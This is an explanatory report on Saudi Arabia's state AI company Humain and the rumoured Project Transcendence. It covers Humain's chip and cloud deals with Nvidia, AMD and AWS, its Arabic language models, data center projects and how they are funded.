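# Humain and Project Transcendence: the Saudi Public Investment Fund's push into AI

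## What was Project Transcendence, and what is Humain?

Humain is Saudi Arabia's state-owned artificial intelligence company. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it on 12 May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Its business covers data centers, rented computing power, Arabic language models, and the software that uses them. Since November 2026, PIF has held 51% of the company and the state oil company Aramco has held 49%, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026).

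Six months before Humain launched, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources who described a planned Saudi AI venture called Project Transcendence, with backing of up to $100 billion. Some accounts treat the plan and Humain as the same thing, and they may well be. But the $100 billion figure was reported for the plan, and nobody has documented that amount of backing for Humain.

### PIF, Vision 2030 and the megawatt

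A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns, often funded by oil revenue. Many such funds mainly buy stakes in companies abroad. PIF, which has about $900 billion in assets, does more than 60% of its business inside Saudi Arabia, and it founds companies in industries that the government wants the country to have. It was established in 1971 and did little more than hold the state's shares in listed firms until after Mohammed bin Salman became its chairman in 2015.

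A year later the government published Vision 2030, its plan to make the economy less dependent on oil. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, says oil has historically made up more than 40% of GDP and 80% of export revenue. In the plan, AI is a possible replacement export. Saudi Arabia would run data centers and rent their computing power to customers in Africa and Asia.

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models; Nvidia's and AMD's are called GPUs. An AI data center is a building full of these chips. Its owners usually state its size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW) of electric power. Chips differ a lot in speed and owners replace them every few years, so a chip count soon goes out of date. Power supply and cooling limit how many chips a site can hold.

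Humain's early plans give a rough ratio of power to chips. PYMNTS's *Saudi Arabia Unveils $10 Billion VC Fund* reports plans to put 18,000 Nvidia chips in a 50 MW data center and about 180,000 in a 500 MW one. That is 2.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, or roughly 360,000 chips per gigawatt. The ratio changes with each generation of chips. A figure in megawatts can also describe a target, a signed contract or an operating site, so it helps to check which one is meant.

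### What Bloomberg reported in November 2024

In late October 2024, people in the industry expected PIF to announce an AI group with access to $100 billion at the Future Investment Initiative, the annual investor conference in Riyadh, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi government plans $100 billion AI and data infrastructure group*. The announcement didn't come, but a week later Bloomberg published the story by Nair, Martin and Ludlow, *Saudi Arabia plans $100 billion AI powerhouse to rival UAE tech hub*.

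Their sources asked for anonymity because the plans were not public. They described a state-backed entity that would invest in data centers, startups and other AI infrastructure, recruit talent from abroad and persuade technology companies to bring resources to the kingdom. Several government bodies might eventually take part. Saudi officials had told others that they wanted a national champion at least as big as G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company.

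The model for the new entity was Alat, a PIF manufacturing company that the crown prince launched in February 2024 and chairs. Alat has $100 billion of PIF capital, according to Bloomberg, and looks for large international companies to invest alongside it. Transcendence would do the same in AI, with the Saudi side offering infrastructure and capital. It might begin with a $5 billion to $10 billion AI hub that PIF and Google were already planning.

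The article's first sentence puts the sum at "as much as $100 billion", but further down it says the amount "could be" $50 billion to $100 billion. It gives no timetable and doesn't say how much would come from PIF and how much from its partners. It also mentions that Neom, the crown prince's desert megaproject, was facing funding cuts as the kingdom projected years of budget deficits.

Another recently leaked figure for Saudi AI investment had not led to a launch. In March 2024, people familiar with the matter described early talks between PIF and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz about an AI fund of up to $40 billion. MEED's *Saudi Arabia plans $100bn AI and data entity* (2024) notes that no such fund appeared at Riyadh's AI summit that September.

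The evidence for Project Transcendence comes mainly from one Bloomberg report, in which named journalists cite several unnamed sources. The Saudi government did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Other outlets added little evidence of their own. MEED attributes the plan to Bloomberg, and Middle East AI News says Bloomberg confirmed the rumors but notes that the details came from confidential sources. This is decent evidence that officials were discussing such a plan, but weak evidence that anyone had approved the money.

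Later pages are less careful. Arabic Agentic AI's *Project Transcendence* describes an initiative "announced in late 2024", although the only announcement was Bloomberg's article. Silicon Canals' *Saudi Arabia launches $100 billion AI infrastructure fund* attributes the $100 billion to Humain, which it describes as a fund backed jointly by PIF and a consortium of US technology firms. Humain is an operating company with two shareholders, both Saudi. The same figure was already associated with Alat, which probably added to the confusion. *Building an AI Oasis*, a newsletter item based on a New York Times report, gives $100 billion as the amount for "AI and other technologies" and then discusses Alat.

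Neither PIF nor the government has used the name Project Transcendence or committed $100 billion to it in any statement found so far. The closest figure is in *HumAIn* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies, which reports a PIF allocation of more than $40 billion to AI ventures, including Humain. The allocated money may not all have been spent. The Middle East Institute gives the same figure in nearly the same words, so the two probably share an origin and should count as one source.

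### The Google hub, and whether Humain is the successor

The hub was always the best-documented part of the story. PIF and Google Cloud had signed a partnership for it at the Riyadh conference on 30 October 2024, a week before Bloomberg's article. Google Cloud (2024) said the hub would be near Dammam, on the Gulf coast, and forecast that it would add $71 billion to Saudi GDP over eight years.

On 13 May 2025, the day after Humain's launch, the partners announced that the hub was moving ahead. Google Cloud (2025) put the joint investment at $10 billion, the top of Bloomberg's range, and said the hub would launch with Humain. In practice the hub is an expansion of Google's existing Dammam cloud region. It would offer Google's Gemini models to customers in the region, running on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The forecast benefits were now for the United States: $35 billion for the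 economy and 11,000 jobs by 2040, according to a study that Google Cloud had commissioned. President Trump was visiting Riyadh on the day of the announcement. It is unclear how much of the $10 billion the partners have spent since then, or whether the hub has opened.

There are several reasons to see Humain as what became of Transcendence. It is tied to the hub, has the same chairman as Alat, covers much of what Bloomberg's sources described, and has taken in AI assets from other state companies. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia creates future AI powerhouse called Humain* calls the launch "long-awaited".

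But this is inference, because PIF's launch release does not mention Transcendence and gives no sum. The planning Bloomberg heard about in 2024 quite likely produced Humain in 2025, perhaps in altered form, but that does not mean Humain has $100 billion or was ever promised it.

### Humain's launch and structure

PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) describes a company that will "operate and invest across the artificial intelligence (AI) value chain", with the crown prince as chairman. The company is also meant to "streamline various data center initiatives" and procure hardware, which suggests that PIF saw its existing efforts as scattered. The timing was deliberate. FTI Consulting, which distributed material for PIF in the United States, emailed the release that morning with a note linking it to Trump's visit.

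The release does not name a chief executive. That was Tareq Amin, a Jordanian-American technologist who had been running Aramco Digital, Aramco's technology subsidiary, according to the Milken Institute's *Tareq Amin*. The same biography divides Humain's work into four layers:

- infrastructure, meaning the data centers and the chips inside them
- cloud, the renting out of that computing power
- data and models, chiefly Arabic language models
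- applications, the products that businesses and the public use

On launch day, Middle East AI News published a longer list of executives and products, which a footnote credited to Humain's AI assistant.

Humain took over people and assets from other state bodies in different ways. The clearest merger is with the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), an older PIF company, which says on its website that it "is now part of HUMAIN" (SCAI, 2025).

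The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) is a government agency formed in 2019 to oversee the national AI strategy. Humain took over SDAIA's main language model, but nothing indicates that the agency itself became part of the company.

Humain's chief executive came from Aramco Digital, and the business was to follow. When Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet for a stake in Humain, Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* listed Aramco Digital among the oil company's AI assets. Aramco and PIF gave no details at that point of what would move. No document has surfaced that shows Humain absorbing Tonomus, Neom's technology company.

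### ALLaM, Humain Chat and Humain One

Humain took over ALLaM, a family of large language models for Arabic and English, from SDAIA. Models trained mostly on English text tend to handle Arabic badly, partly because their vocabulary of word fragments suits English and splits Arabic words into many small pieces. SDAIA's researchers added Arabic fragments to the vocabulary and trained on a mixture of the two languages. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2024) gives benchmark results for versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Humain's flagship is a later version with 34 billion parameters, so those results are only a rough guide to its performance.

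On 25 August 2025 Humain released that version to the public through Humain Chat, a chatbot for the web and phones. It searches the web, accepts speech in several Arabic dialects and runs entirely on servers in the kingdom. At launch it was available only inside Saudi Arabia, as Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM* noted.

In the headline of its announcement, HUMAIN (2025) calls ALLaM 34B the world's most advanced "Arabic-first" model. The body text makes a narrower claim, that it is the most advanced Arabic model "built in the Arab world", based on a check by the Canadian AI company Cohere using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This claim excludes the strongest general models, which also handle Arabic but were built elsewhere. Cohere later became Humain's partner in building Arabic models.

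The only outside test of the chatbot found so far is small. In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, Nacar (2025) typed 23 prompts into Humain Chat five times each, because Humain offered no other access to the model, and had three American models grade the 115 answers from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.92 for both writing tasks and mixed Arabic and English, 4.74 for formal Arabic, 4.64 for reasoning and 4.21 for dialects. Nacar concludes that the model is ready for real-world use.

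The grades are hard to trust. When asked in Najdi, the dialect of the Riyadh region, about the weather, the chatbot often answered with a summary in English, yet the graders gave Najdi a perfect mark for dialect fidelity. Scores for the five dialects range from about 3.8 for Najdi, Hijazi and Egyptian down to 2.73 for Levantine. They average about 3.5, which does not match the 4.21 that Nacar reports for the dialect category. No other model answered the same prompts, so the test cannot rank ALLaM against others. The written examples are more informative than the scores. In them, the chatbot generally understood dialect but tended to reply in formal Arabic.

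Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Horizon computers and Humain One among Humain's later products. Humain One is an operating system for businesses that Humain built on ALLaM and introduced in October 2025. The company gave no user numbers when it launched Humain Chat, and no usage figures for the chatbot or Humain One have turned up since.

Humain also has another Arabic model besides ALLaM, called humain-m3, which it commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax and presented in September 2026. According to Middle East AI News (2026), the model has 428 billion parameters, more than twelve times as many as ALLaM 34B, and its training included over a trillion tokens (word fragments) of native Arabic text. By Humain's own figures, it had the highest average score of the leading models tested on seven public Arabic benchmarks. Businesses can try it as a research preview, and Humain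 plans to release the weights once safety training is complete.

The Chinese design underlying the new model, humain-m3, contrasts awkwardly with the launch of Humain Chat, when the company presented ALLaM 34B as the work of more than 120 specialists who had built it "from the ground up" in Saudi Arabia. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the deal as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partnerships.

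At an event in Riyadh in November 2026, Amin said that a model with 3 trillion parameters, billed as the world's largest with open weights, would be available in Saudi Arabia in December. A training platform called Humain+ would follow in 2027 (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*). "Available in Saudi Arabia" could mean that Humain trained the model or that it will host someone else's.

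## What has Humain agreed with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon?

Humain's three main American suppliers are the chip companies Nvidia and AMD and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). Humain has announced very large targets with each of them, but the companies have published only press releases about their plans, not contracts. The next steps that have dates are much smaller than the targets.

| Supplier | Largest target | Next step with a date | Running by September 2026 |
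|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips in Saudi Arabia and the US by late 2028 | Up to 84 MW by August 2027 | A cloud service, size not disclosed |
| AMD | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Up to 250 MW, starting in 2027 | Some systems, size not disclosed |
| AWS | Up to 150,000 chips, no date | Up to 50 MW by 2028 | Nothing announced |

Some binding orders must exist, because Nvidia chips have arrived and AMD systems are running. The size and price of those orders are not public. Humain has also announced deals with two other American chip designers, Qualcomm and Groq, for chips that run trained models.

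### Nvidia: 500 MW, then 600,000 chips

The first Nvidia deal came on 13 May 2025, the day after Humain's launch. NVIDIA (2025) announced that Humain would build data centers in Saudi Arabia with a projected capacity of up to 500 MW over five years, starting with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300 chips. The GB300 combines Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs and Grace processors.

Humain was to pay for the project, which Nvidia described as "a major investment" by Humain. Nvidia would supply chips, software and expertise and help train thousands of Saudi developers. It gave no price and didn't say outright who would run the machines, though presumably Humain would, since it was building the data centers. The announcement amounts to a statement of intent, and it ends with the usual legal notice that forward-looking statements "are not guarantees of future performance". There may have been a firm order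 for the first 18,000 chips, but Nvidia didn't mention one.

The GPU and power figures in the announcement aren't quite consistent. Nvidia wrote of "several hundred thousand" GPUs in 500 MW, but the plans PYMNTS reported called for about 180,000 with that much power. Even 300,000 would leave only 1.7 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia may have been counting replacements over the five years, or it may have used the phrase loosely.

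Humain raised its target six months later. On 19 November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, HUMAIN (2025) announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years. Some would now go to the United States, where Humain would develop data centers with Global AI, an American infrastructure company. Humain did not say how many chips each country would get.

The 600,000 may not all be chips. The summary at the top of Humain's announcement says "up to 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs", but the text below it refers to 600,000 of Nvidia's "latest AI infrastructure technologies", which could include other hardware. Humain gave no price and no schedule within the three years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned Humain three times on an earnings call that day, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* (Kahn, 2025). Nvidia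 evidently wanted investors to know about this customer, but that doesn't oblige Humain to buy anything. The US export approval that came with the announcement covered up to 35,000 chips for Humain, about 6% of the target, according to Newswav's *Saudi AI firm Humain signs major Nvidia chip deal after US approval*.

### Did the first 18,000 chips arrive?

At least some Nvidia chips have arrived. In late 2025 Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, announced the first shipment and said his team would have everything running before the new year. Young's *Saudi PIF-backed HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* reports the delivery but doesn't give the number of chips.

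In September 2026 Humain launched a cloud service on Nvidia chips, with the Saudi Ministry of Commerce among the first customers. The ministry uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. Humain said utilization was above 90%. Middle East AI News may be right to read this as confirmation that demand exceeds supply, but Humain has not disclosed the size of the cluster, and a small one is easy to fill.

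The cloud also runs on different hardware from the GB300 supercomputer that Humain promised in May 2025. Its HGX B300 servers have the same Blackwell Ultra GPUs but no Grace processors. So the launch doesn't show that Humain has finished the supercomputer, which it had by then assigned to a project with Elon Musk's company xAI. No public confirmation has turned up that all 18,000 chips arrived.

### The October 2026 expansion

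Humain's latest Nvidia plan is smaller and more specific. It covers up to 84 MW, of which 50 MW is for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the breakdown, much of it from The National's reporting:

- 14 MW of Blackwell Ultra systems, about 6,000 chips, with deployment starting in the last quarter of 2026
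- 50 MW of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation, for the US customer, with a target date of June 2027
- 20 MW of Vera Rubin systems for Humain's own cloud, with a target date of July or August 2027

The two Vera Rubin projects total roughly 21,000 chips. Both were still subject to final agreements and deployment plans, so five-sixths of the announced capacity was not yet firm. The other 14 MW had no such condition, so an order for those chips may already have existed. Humain's announcement gave no contract value or financing terms.

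Humain also has not said whether the 84 MW counts toward its earlier targets or adds to them. When it launched its cloud in September, Humain planned to reach roughly 35 MW by mid-2027. The 14 MW of Blackwell Ultra and the 20 MW for Humain's cloud total 34 MW, so the September and October announcements may well describe much of the same equipment.

### From chips to megawatts

Humain's targets switch between chips and megawatts. The October plan gives both, which makes it possible to convert one into the other:

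- 84 MW divided by 27,000 chips is about 3.1 kilowatts per chip.
- 600,000 chips at 3.1 kilowatts each would need about 1.9 GW.
- 27,000 chips are 4.5% of 600,000.

The plan works out at 2.3 kilowatts per Blackwell Ultra chip and 3.3 per Vera Rubin chip. If Humain mostly buys newer chips between now and late 2028, 600,000 of them will need closer to 2 GW.

The 600,000 chips could also need much more than 1.9 GW. *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) reports that a Japanese project will use 140 MW for 27,500 Rubin chips. At that rate of 5.1 kilowatts per chip, 600,000 chips would need about 3.1 GW. The difference may arise because the Japanese figure covers the whole site, including cooling and spare capacity, while Humain's covers only the computing equipment. Humain has not explained what its megawatts include, so 1.9 GW is best treated as a low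 estimate.

### AMD: from 500 MW to a joint venture with Cisco

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, announced its own deal with Humain on 13 May 2025. The two companies "will invest up to $10B" to deploy 500 MW of computing capacity over five years, in data centers from Saudi Arabia to the United States, according to AMD (2025). Humain would oversee the buildings, power systems and fiber connections, and AMD would supply the chips and software.

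AMD did not say how the companies would divide the $10 billion. It would be taking a large risk if it put up half the money, but not if it mainly sold chips to Humain. Its announcement is worded more firmly than Nvidia's, with an "agreement" under which the parties "will invest", but the legal notice at the end refers only to "expected plans to deploy up to 500 megawatts".

Middle East AI News' *Saudi forms AI-focused $10B joint venture with AMD* reported that the partners would start with 50 MW by the fourth quarter of 2025, through a joint venture that also included Cisco, an American networking equipment maker. AMD's own announcement mentions neither the 50 MW nor the joint venture, and gives a vaguer goal of "multi-exaflop capacity by early 2026". An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. At the low numerical precision that AI models use, roughly a thousand current AMD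 chips could provide a few exaflops and would need only a few megawatts.

The companies were still planning a joint venture in November, so the report of one was premature. AMD (2025) set out the plans on the day that Humain announced its 600,000 Nvidia chips. AMD, Cisco and Humain would be the founding investors. Humain would contribute data center capacity, and AMD and Cisco would be the exclusive technology suppliers. The venture would begin operating in 2026. Its first phase would be 100 MW, using AMD's upcoming MI450 chips, and it would reach up to 1 GW by 2030.

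The partners did not disclose how much each would invest, or whether the 1 GW included the 500 MW from May. They argued that there was demand. In a Cisco survey, 91% of Saudi organizations planned to deploy AI agents, but only 29% had robust GPU capacity. However, Cisco sells equipment for closing that gap, and planning to deploy AI agents does not commit an organization to renting chips.

By the end of August 2026, Humain was renting out systems with AMD's MI355X chips to customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad, according to AMD (2026). This is better evidence of progress than any of the targets, because the equipment is already running. But AMD didn't say how many chips or megawatts were involved, and the MI355X belongs to an older generation than the MI450, which the partners had chosen for the venture's first phase.

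The next phase is up to 250 MW of AMD's MI400 series, the generation that includes the MI450. The joint venture plans to start deploying it in 2027 and bring the first capacity online in the second half of that year. AMD did not mention the 100 MW phase again. It most likely slipped from 2026 to 2027 and became part of the larger plan. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, called the working systems "an important milestone", and AMD said the venture was still on track for up to 1 GW by 2030. Even if all 250 MW is running by the end of 2027, the partners would have to add another 750 MW in the following three years to reach 1 GW.

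### Amazon: the AI Zone and the separate AWS region

AWS has two projects in Saudi Arabia that are easy to confuse because they cost similar amounts. The older one is AWS's own cloud region, a group of data centers from which it will sell its general services, such as storage and databases. Amazon announced the region in March 2024, more than a year before Humain existed, with a planned investment of more than $5.3 billion. AWS is paying for the region and will run it. In August 2026 Amazon said the work was on track for a December 2026 launch. No report of its opening had appeared by 5 December.

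The second project is the "AI Zone", which AWS and Humain announced in May 2025. They planned to invest "$5 billion-plus" together, which Amazon said was on top of the money for the region. The money covers AI infrastructure, AWS services and training, so not all of it is for data centers. As part of the training, AWS committed to teach cloud computing and generative AI to 100,000 Saudi citizens. Some of the rest may be money that Humain spends as an AWS customer, though the companies haven't specified this.

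HUMAIN and AWS also haven't said how they will share the cost of the AI Zone. A year later, in May 2026, HUMAIN was still describing the $5 billion as a "joint plan". But AWS's general manager for the Middle East, Madhavi Reddy, put AWS's capital investment in the kingdom at more than $10.3 billion, including its cloud region, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"أمازون ويب" تستثمر 10.3 مليار دولار في السعودية .. ومنطقة سحابية في ديسمبر* (2026). Subtracting the $5.3 billion for the cloud region leaves $5 billion, the same sum as the AI Zone. Reddy may have been counting the whole joint investment as Amazon's, or AWS may be paying for most of it.

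In November 2025, Amazon (2025) announced plans to "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 AI chips in the AI Zone in Riyadh. They would be a mixture of Nvidia GB300s and Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Humain said the same day that AWS would deploy and manage the chips, but described all 150,000 as Nvidia GPUs. Neither company gave a date for reaching 150,000.

Humain would also join AWS's reseller program and sell AWS services to its own customers. AWS became Humain's "preferred AI partner", though Humain also has deals with AMD and Cisco. Amin called the AI Zone the start of "a multi-gigawatt journey" for the two companies.

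The first capacity figure with a date came in August 2026, when Amazon said that AWS and Humain would make up to 50 MW available in the AI Zone by 2028. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, this is enough for about 16,000 chips. Trainium chips tend to use less power than Nvidia's, so the number could be a good deal higher, but not 150,000, which would leave a third of a kilowatt for each. AWS and Humain may add more later, but the part of the AI Zone that has a deadline is probably a small fraction of what they announced in 2025.

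### Do the targets add up?

Taken at face value, the three largest targets add up to about 3.3 GW: 1.9 GW for the Nvidia chips, 1 GW for AMD and nearly 0.5 GW for AWS. But Humain aims for up to 1.9 GW in total by 2030, according to Middle East AI News.

Double counting probably explains some of the difference. Humain announced the AWS chips in the same release as the 600,000 and described them as Nvidia GPUs, so it may well have included them in that number. This would bring the total down to 2.9 GW. The Nvidia plan also includes sites in the United States, which might not count toward the 1.9 GW, but to close the gap that way, Humain would have to put about 300,000 chips there, half of the Nvidia total. It seems more likely that the targets, which all say "up to", are ceilings and that Humain does not expect to reach all of them.

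## How much has been built, and who pays for it?

Humain has AI systems running in Saudi Arabia but has not disclosed their total size. The evidence suggests tens of megawatts, or perhaps a hundred, against a target of 3 GW by 2030. Its total funding is also unclear. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash, and a state infrastructure fund has agreed to lend up to $667 million, but PIF hasn't said how much it has put into the company.

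### 1.9 GW or 3 GW by 2030?

In September 2026 Humain was aiming for 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). Two months later, PIF and Aramco gave the 2030 target as 3 GW in a press release that Abdel Azim reproduces.

They did not explain the difference. The new figure came with the Aramco deal, but Aramco's main AI data center seems too small to account for the extra gigawatt. According to Middle East AI News, it has 19,000 Groq chips, which would need less than 60 MW even at the 3.1 kilowatts per chip in Humain's latest Nvidia plan. Humain may have raised its ambitions, or it may now be counting cooling power or partners' sites that it left out before.

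Both targets are very large by Saudi standards. Official figures that Hancock cites put the capacity of all the kingdom's data centers at 467 MW in early 2026, up about 400 MW from 68 MW in 2021. By the end of 2030, Humain alone would have to add more than 450 MW a year to reach 1.9 GW, or more than 700 MW a year to reach 3 GW.

### What is running now?

Humain's first two data centers, in Riyadh and Dammam, were supposed to be open by now. In August 2025, Tareq Amin said that the company had broken ground on both and that he expected them to launch in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025).

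*Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (Le Maistre, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Humain had deployed several facilities with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm hardware. That is real progress for a company less than a year and a half old. But there are no public figures for the facilities' power, and no confirmation that either of the first two sites has reached 100 MW.

Humain planned for its Nvidia cloud to reach about 35 MW by mid-2027, so the service was presumably smaller when it launched in September 2026. The AMD and Qualcomm systems and Aramco's Groq center would add to that capacity. The first 18,000 Nvidia chips could account for another 50 MW if they are all running, but nobody has confirmed that they are.

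### What is under construction?

The clearest construction start is at Oxagon, the industrial city in Neom, on the Red Sea coast. On 31 August 2026 Humain and DataVolt, a Saudi data center developer, announced that they had begun work on 100 MW of capacity there. They expect it to be available in 2028, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026). It is part of a 360 MW first phase, and DataVolt plans 1.5 GW for the whole campus.

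In February 2025, Neom and DataVolt aimed to have a 1.5 GW first phase of the project operating by 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Only 100 MW now has a target date, which is still 2028.

Humain is also building in Riyadh with Center3, a subsidiary of the Saudi telecom company STC. They have hired contractors for the first 16.2 MW of a 50 MW site, at an estimated $200 million, according to MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026). The work should take 16 months, so it could finish in early 2028. Center3 and Humain have discussed building up to 1 GW together.

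Humain has a larger contract with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology contractor. Humain expanded it from 50 MW to 250 MW, and it is now worth more than 8.77 billion riyals ($2.3 billion), according to *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog post by Nexithon Technologies.

By far the largest project is a 6 GW campus at Al-Saad, about 130 km east of Riyadh. The database MEED Projects lists six plots of 1 GW each, values the campus at $47.9 billion and recorded no progress as of May 2026. It gives a completion date of November 2029, which is hard to believe because Humain doesn't expect to pass 6 GW until 2034.

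In September Humain chose an infrastructure contractor for Al-Saad, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). It used "early contractor involvement", in which the contractor helps plan a project before the design and price are final. In October Humain invited bids to build a 100 MW data center there, with an option to expand to 200 MW. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates that contract at $1 billion.

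| Project | Size | Stage | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxagon, with DataVolt | 100 MW | Under construction | 2028 |
| Riyadh, with Center3 | 16.2 MW, later 50 MW | Contractors hired for first phase | About early 2028 |
| Al Moammar contract | 250 MW | Contractor hired | No date found |
| Al-Saad, first data center | 100 MW, option for 200 MW | Inviting bids | No date found |
| Al-Saad, whole campus | 6 GW | Infrastructure contractor chosen | 2029 in MEED's database |

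The first three projects, counting only the first phase with Center3, total about 370 MW, or an eighth of 3 GW. Some of this capacity may not be new, because the Al Moammar contract may include the sites that Humain started in 2025.

### What did Aramco pay for its 49%?

PIF and Aramco announced in October 2025 that they had signed a non-binding term sheet under which Aramco would buy "a significant minority stake" in Humain. PIF would keep the majority, and both would contribute AI assets, expertise and staff. They closed the deal on 1 November 2026, as Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported.

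Aramco is contributing about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets, in exchange for its 49% stake in Humain. The cash goes to Humain, not to PIF, so Humain can spend it on chips and data centers.

Humain's value can't be worked out from the $2.6 billion and the 49% stake alone, because neither company has published the value of the assets. Dividing $2.6 billion by 49% gives $5.3 billion, but if the assets were worth another $2.6 billion, the result would be $10.6 billion. The owners also haven't said whether Aramco will pay in more cash after 2026. And since the Saudi state controls both companies, the price doesn't show what an outside investor would pay.

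### The two infrastructure loans

A week after the Aramco deal closed, Humain signed two loan agreements with the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender known as Infra. They are the first under Infra's program for financing AI data centers, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies gives the split:

- up to $293 million to buy and deploy chips, covering about 25 MW
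- up to $373 million for substations, transmission lines and grid connections, sized for up to 1 GW

So Humain is financing power connections for 40 times as much capacity as it is financing chips for. This order is sensible because grid connections take a long time to build and last for decades, while chips soon go out of date. But if customers come late or not at all, Humain will have to repay a loan for connections it isn't using.

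The loans grew out of a non-binding framework from January 2026, which envisaged up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW. The loans now on offer total more than half of that amount, but the chip loan covers only a tenth of the 250 MW. The two sides haven't disclosed the interest rates, the repayment periods or how much Humain has borrowed.

The chip loan works out to about $11.7 million per megawatt. At that rate, chips for 3 GW would cost about $35 billion. That estimate is probably too low, because the loan may cover only part of the purchase, with Humain paying the rest.

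It also leaves out the buildings. The Al Moammar contract comes to about $9 million per megawatt and the Center3 contract to about $12 million. Adding either to the chip loan gives $21 million to $24 million per megawatt, or roughly $60 billion to $70 billion for 3 GW. Humain's first deal with AMD, announced in May 2025 at up to $10 billion for 500 MW, implies a similar $20 million per megawatt.

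Humain won't have to pay for all of this itself, because partners such as DataVolt, AMD and Cisco should cover some of it. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal estimates that the kingdom's whole AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, as Hancock reports. The estimate assumes developers complete only about half of the capacity they have announced, and it's unclear whether it includes chips.

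### Why PIF wants others to pay

PIF's net profit more than doubled in 2025 to $17 billion, according to PIF (2026). But it has put $199 billion into domestic priorities since 2021, or around $40 billion a year. Profits on the scale of 2025 would cover less than half of that, so PIF has to borrow, sell assets or get money from the government for the rest. It has $900 billion in assets, but it can't spend a stake in a company without selling it or borrowing against it.

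PIF is not abandoning AI. In a release from September 2026, PIF (2026) still lists it among the fields where the fund will invest "strategically and at scale". But PIF has told the companies it owns to rely on it less, according to Kurt Davis Jr., an Alvarez & Marsal adviser whom Hancock interviewed. Aramco's cash helps with this, although it comes from another state company. For money from outside the state, Humain has other plans:

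- **A data center fund.** Humain is seeking $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for new data centers in the kingdom, according to a Bloomberg report that Hancock cites.
- **A venture fund.** Humain has planned since 2025 to launch a $10 billion fund for AI companies. Amin said in September 2026 that it could start by the end of the year and might be larger.
- **A stock listing.** Amin wants to list Humain in Riyadh and New York by 2029, and the company has begun preparing for it.

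Amin said the venture fund would invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centers or employ people in the kingdom. The fund is therefore partly a way to find customers for the data centers, though it wouldn't pay for them directly.

Aramco's cash and the full Infra loans come to about $3.3 billion, a thirtieth of the $100 billion that Bloomberg's sources mentioned in 2024. The two planned funds would bring the total to about $16 billion, but most of that money is still to be raised.

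PIF's contribution is the biggest unknown. It is probably in the billions, because Humain invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI before the Aramco deal closed. The OECD gives a figure of more than $40 billion for PIF's AI ventures but no separate amount for Humain. The public evidence accounts for only a small part of $100 billion, although a total near that would not be absurd given what 3 GW is likely to cost.

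### Who will use the capacity?

Saudi customers alone are unlikely to fill 3 GW. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that the kingdom has 12 watts of data center capacity per person, compared with about 50 in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Another 3 GW would raise the Saudi figure to about 90 watts, well above either country's current level. Humain therefore needs foreign customers, and the largest it has named is xAI.

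Musk announced in November 2025 that xAI planned to build a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia with Humain, using Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). No report has turned up that construction has started. Humain later invested $3 billion in xAI and received shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, when xAI and SpaceX merged. The investment gives Humain a share in the profits of a leading AI developer. It also makes the project weaker evidence of demand, since Humain invested in its own prospective customer.

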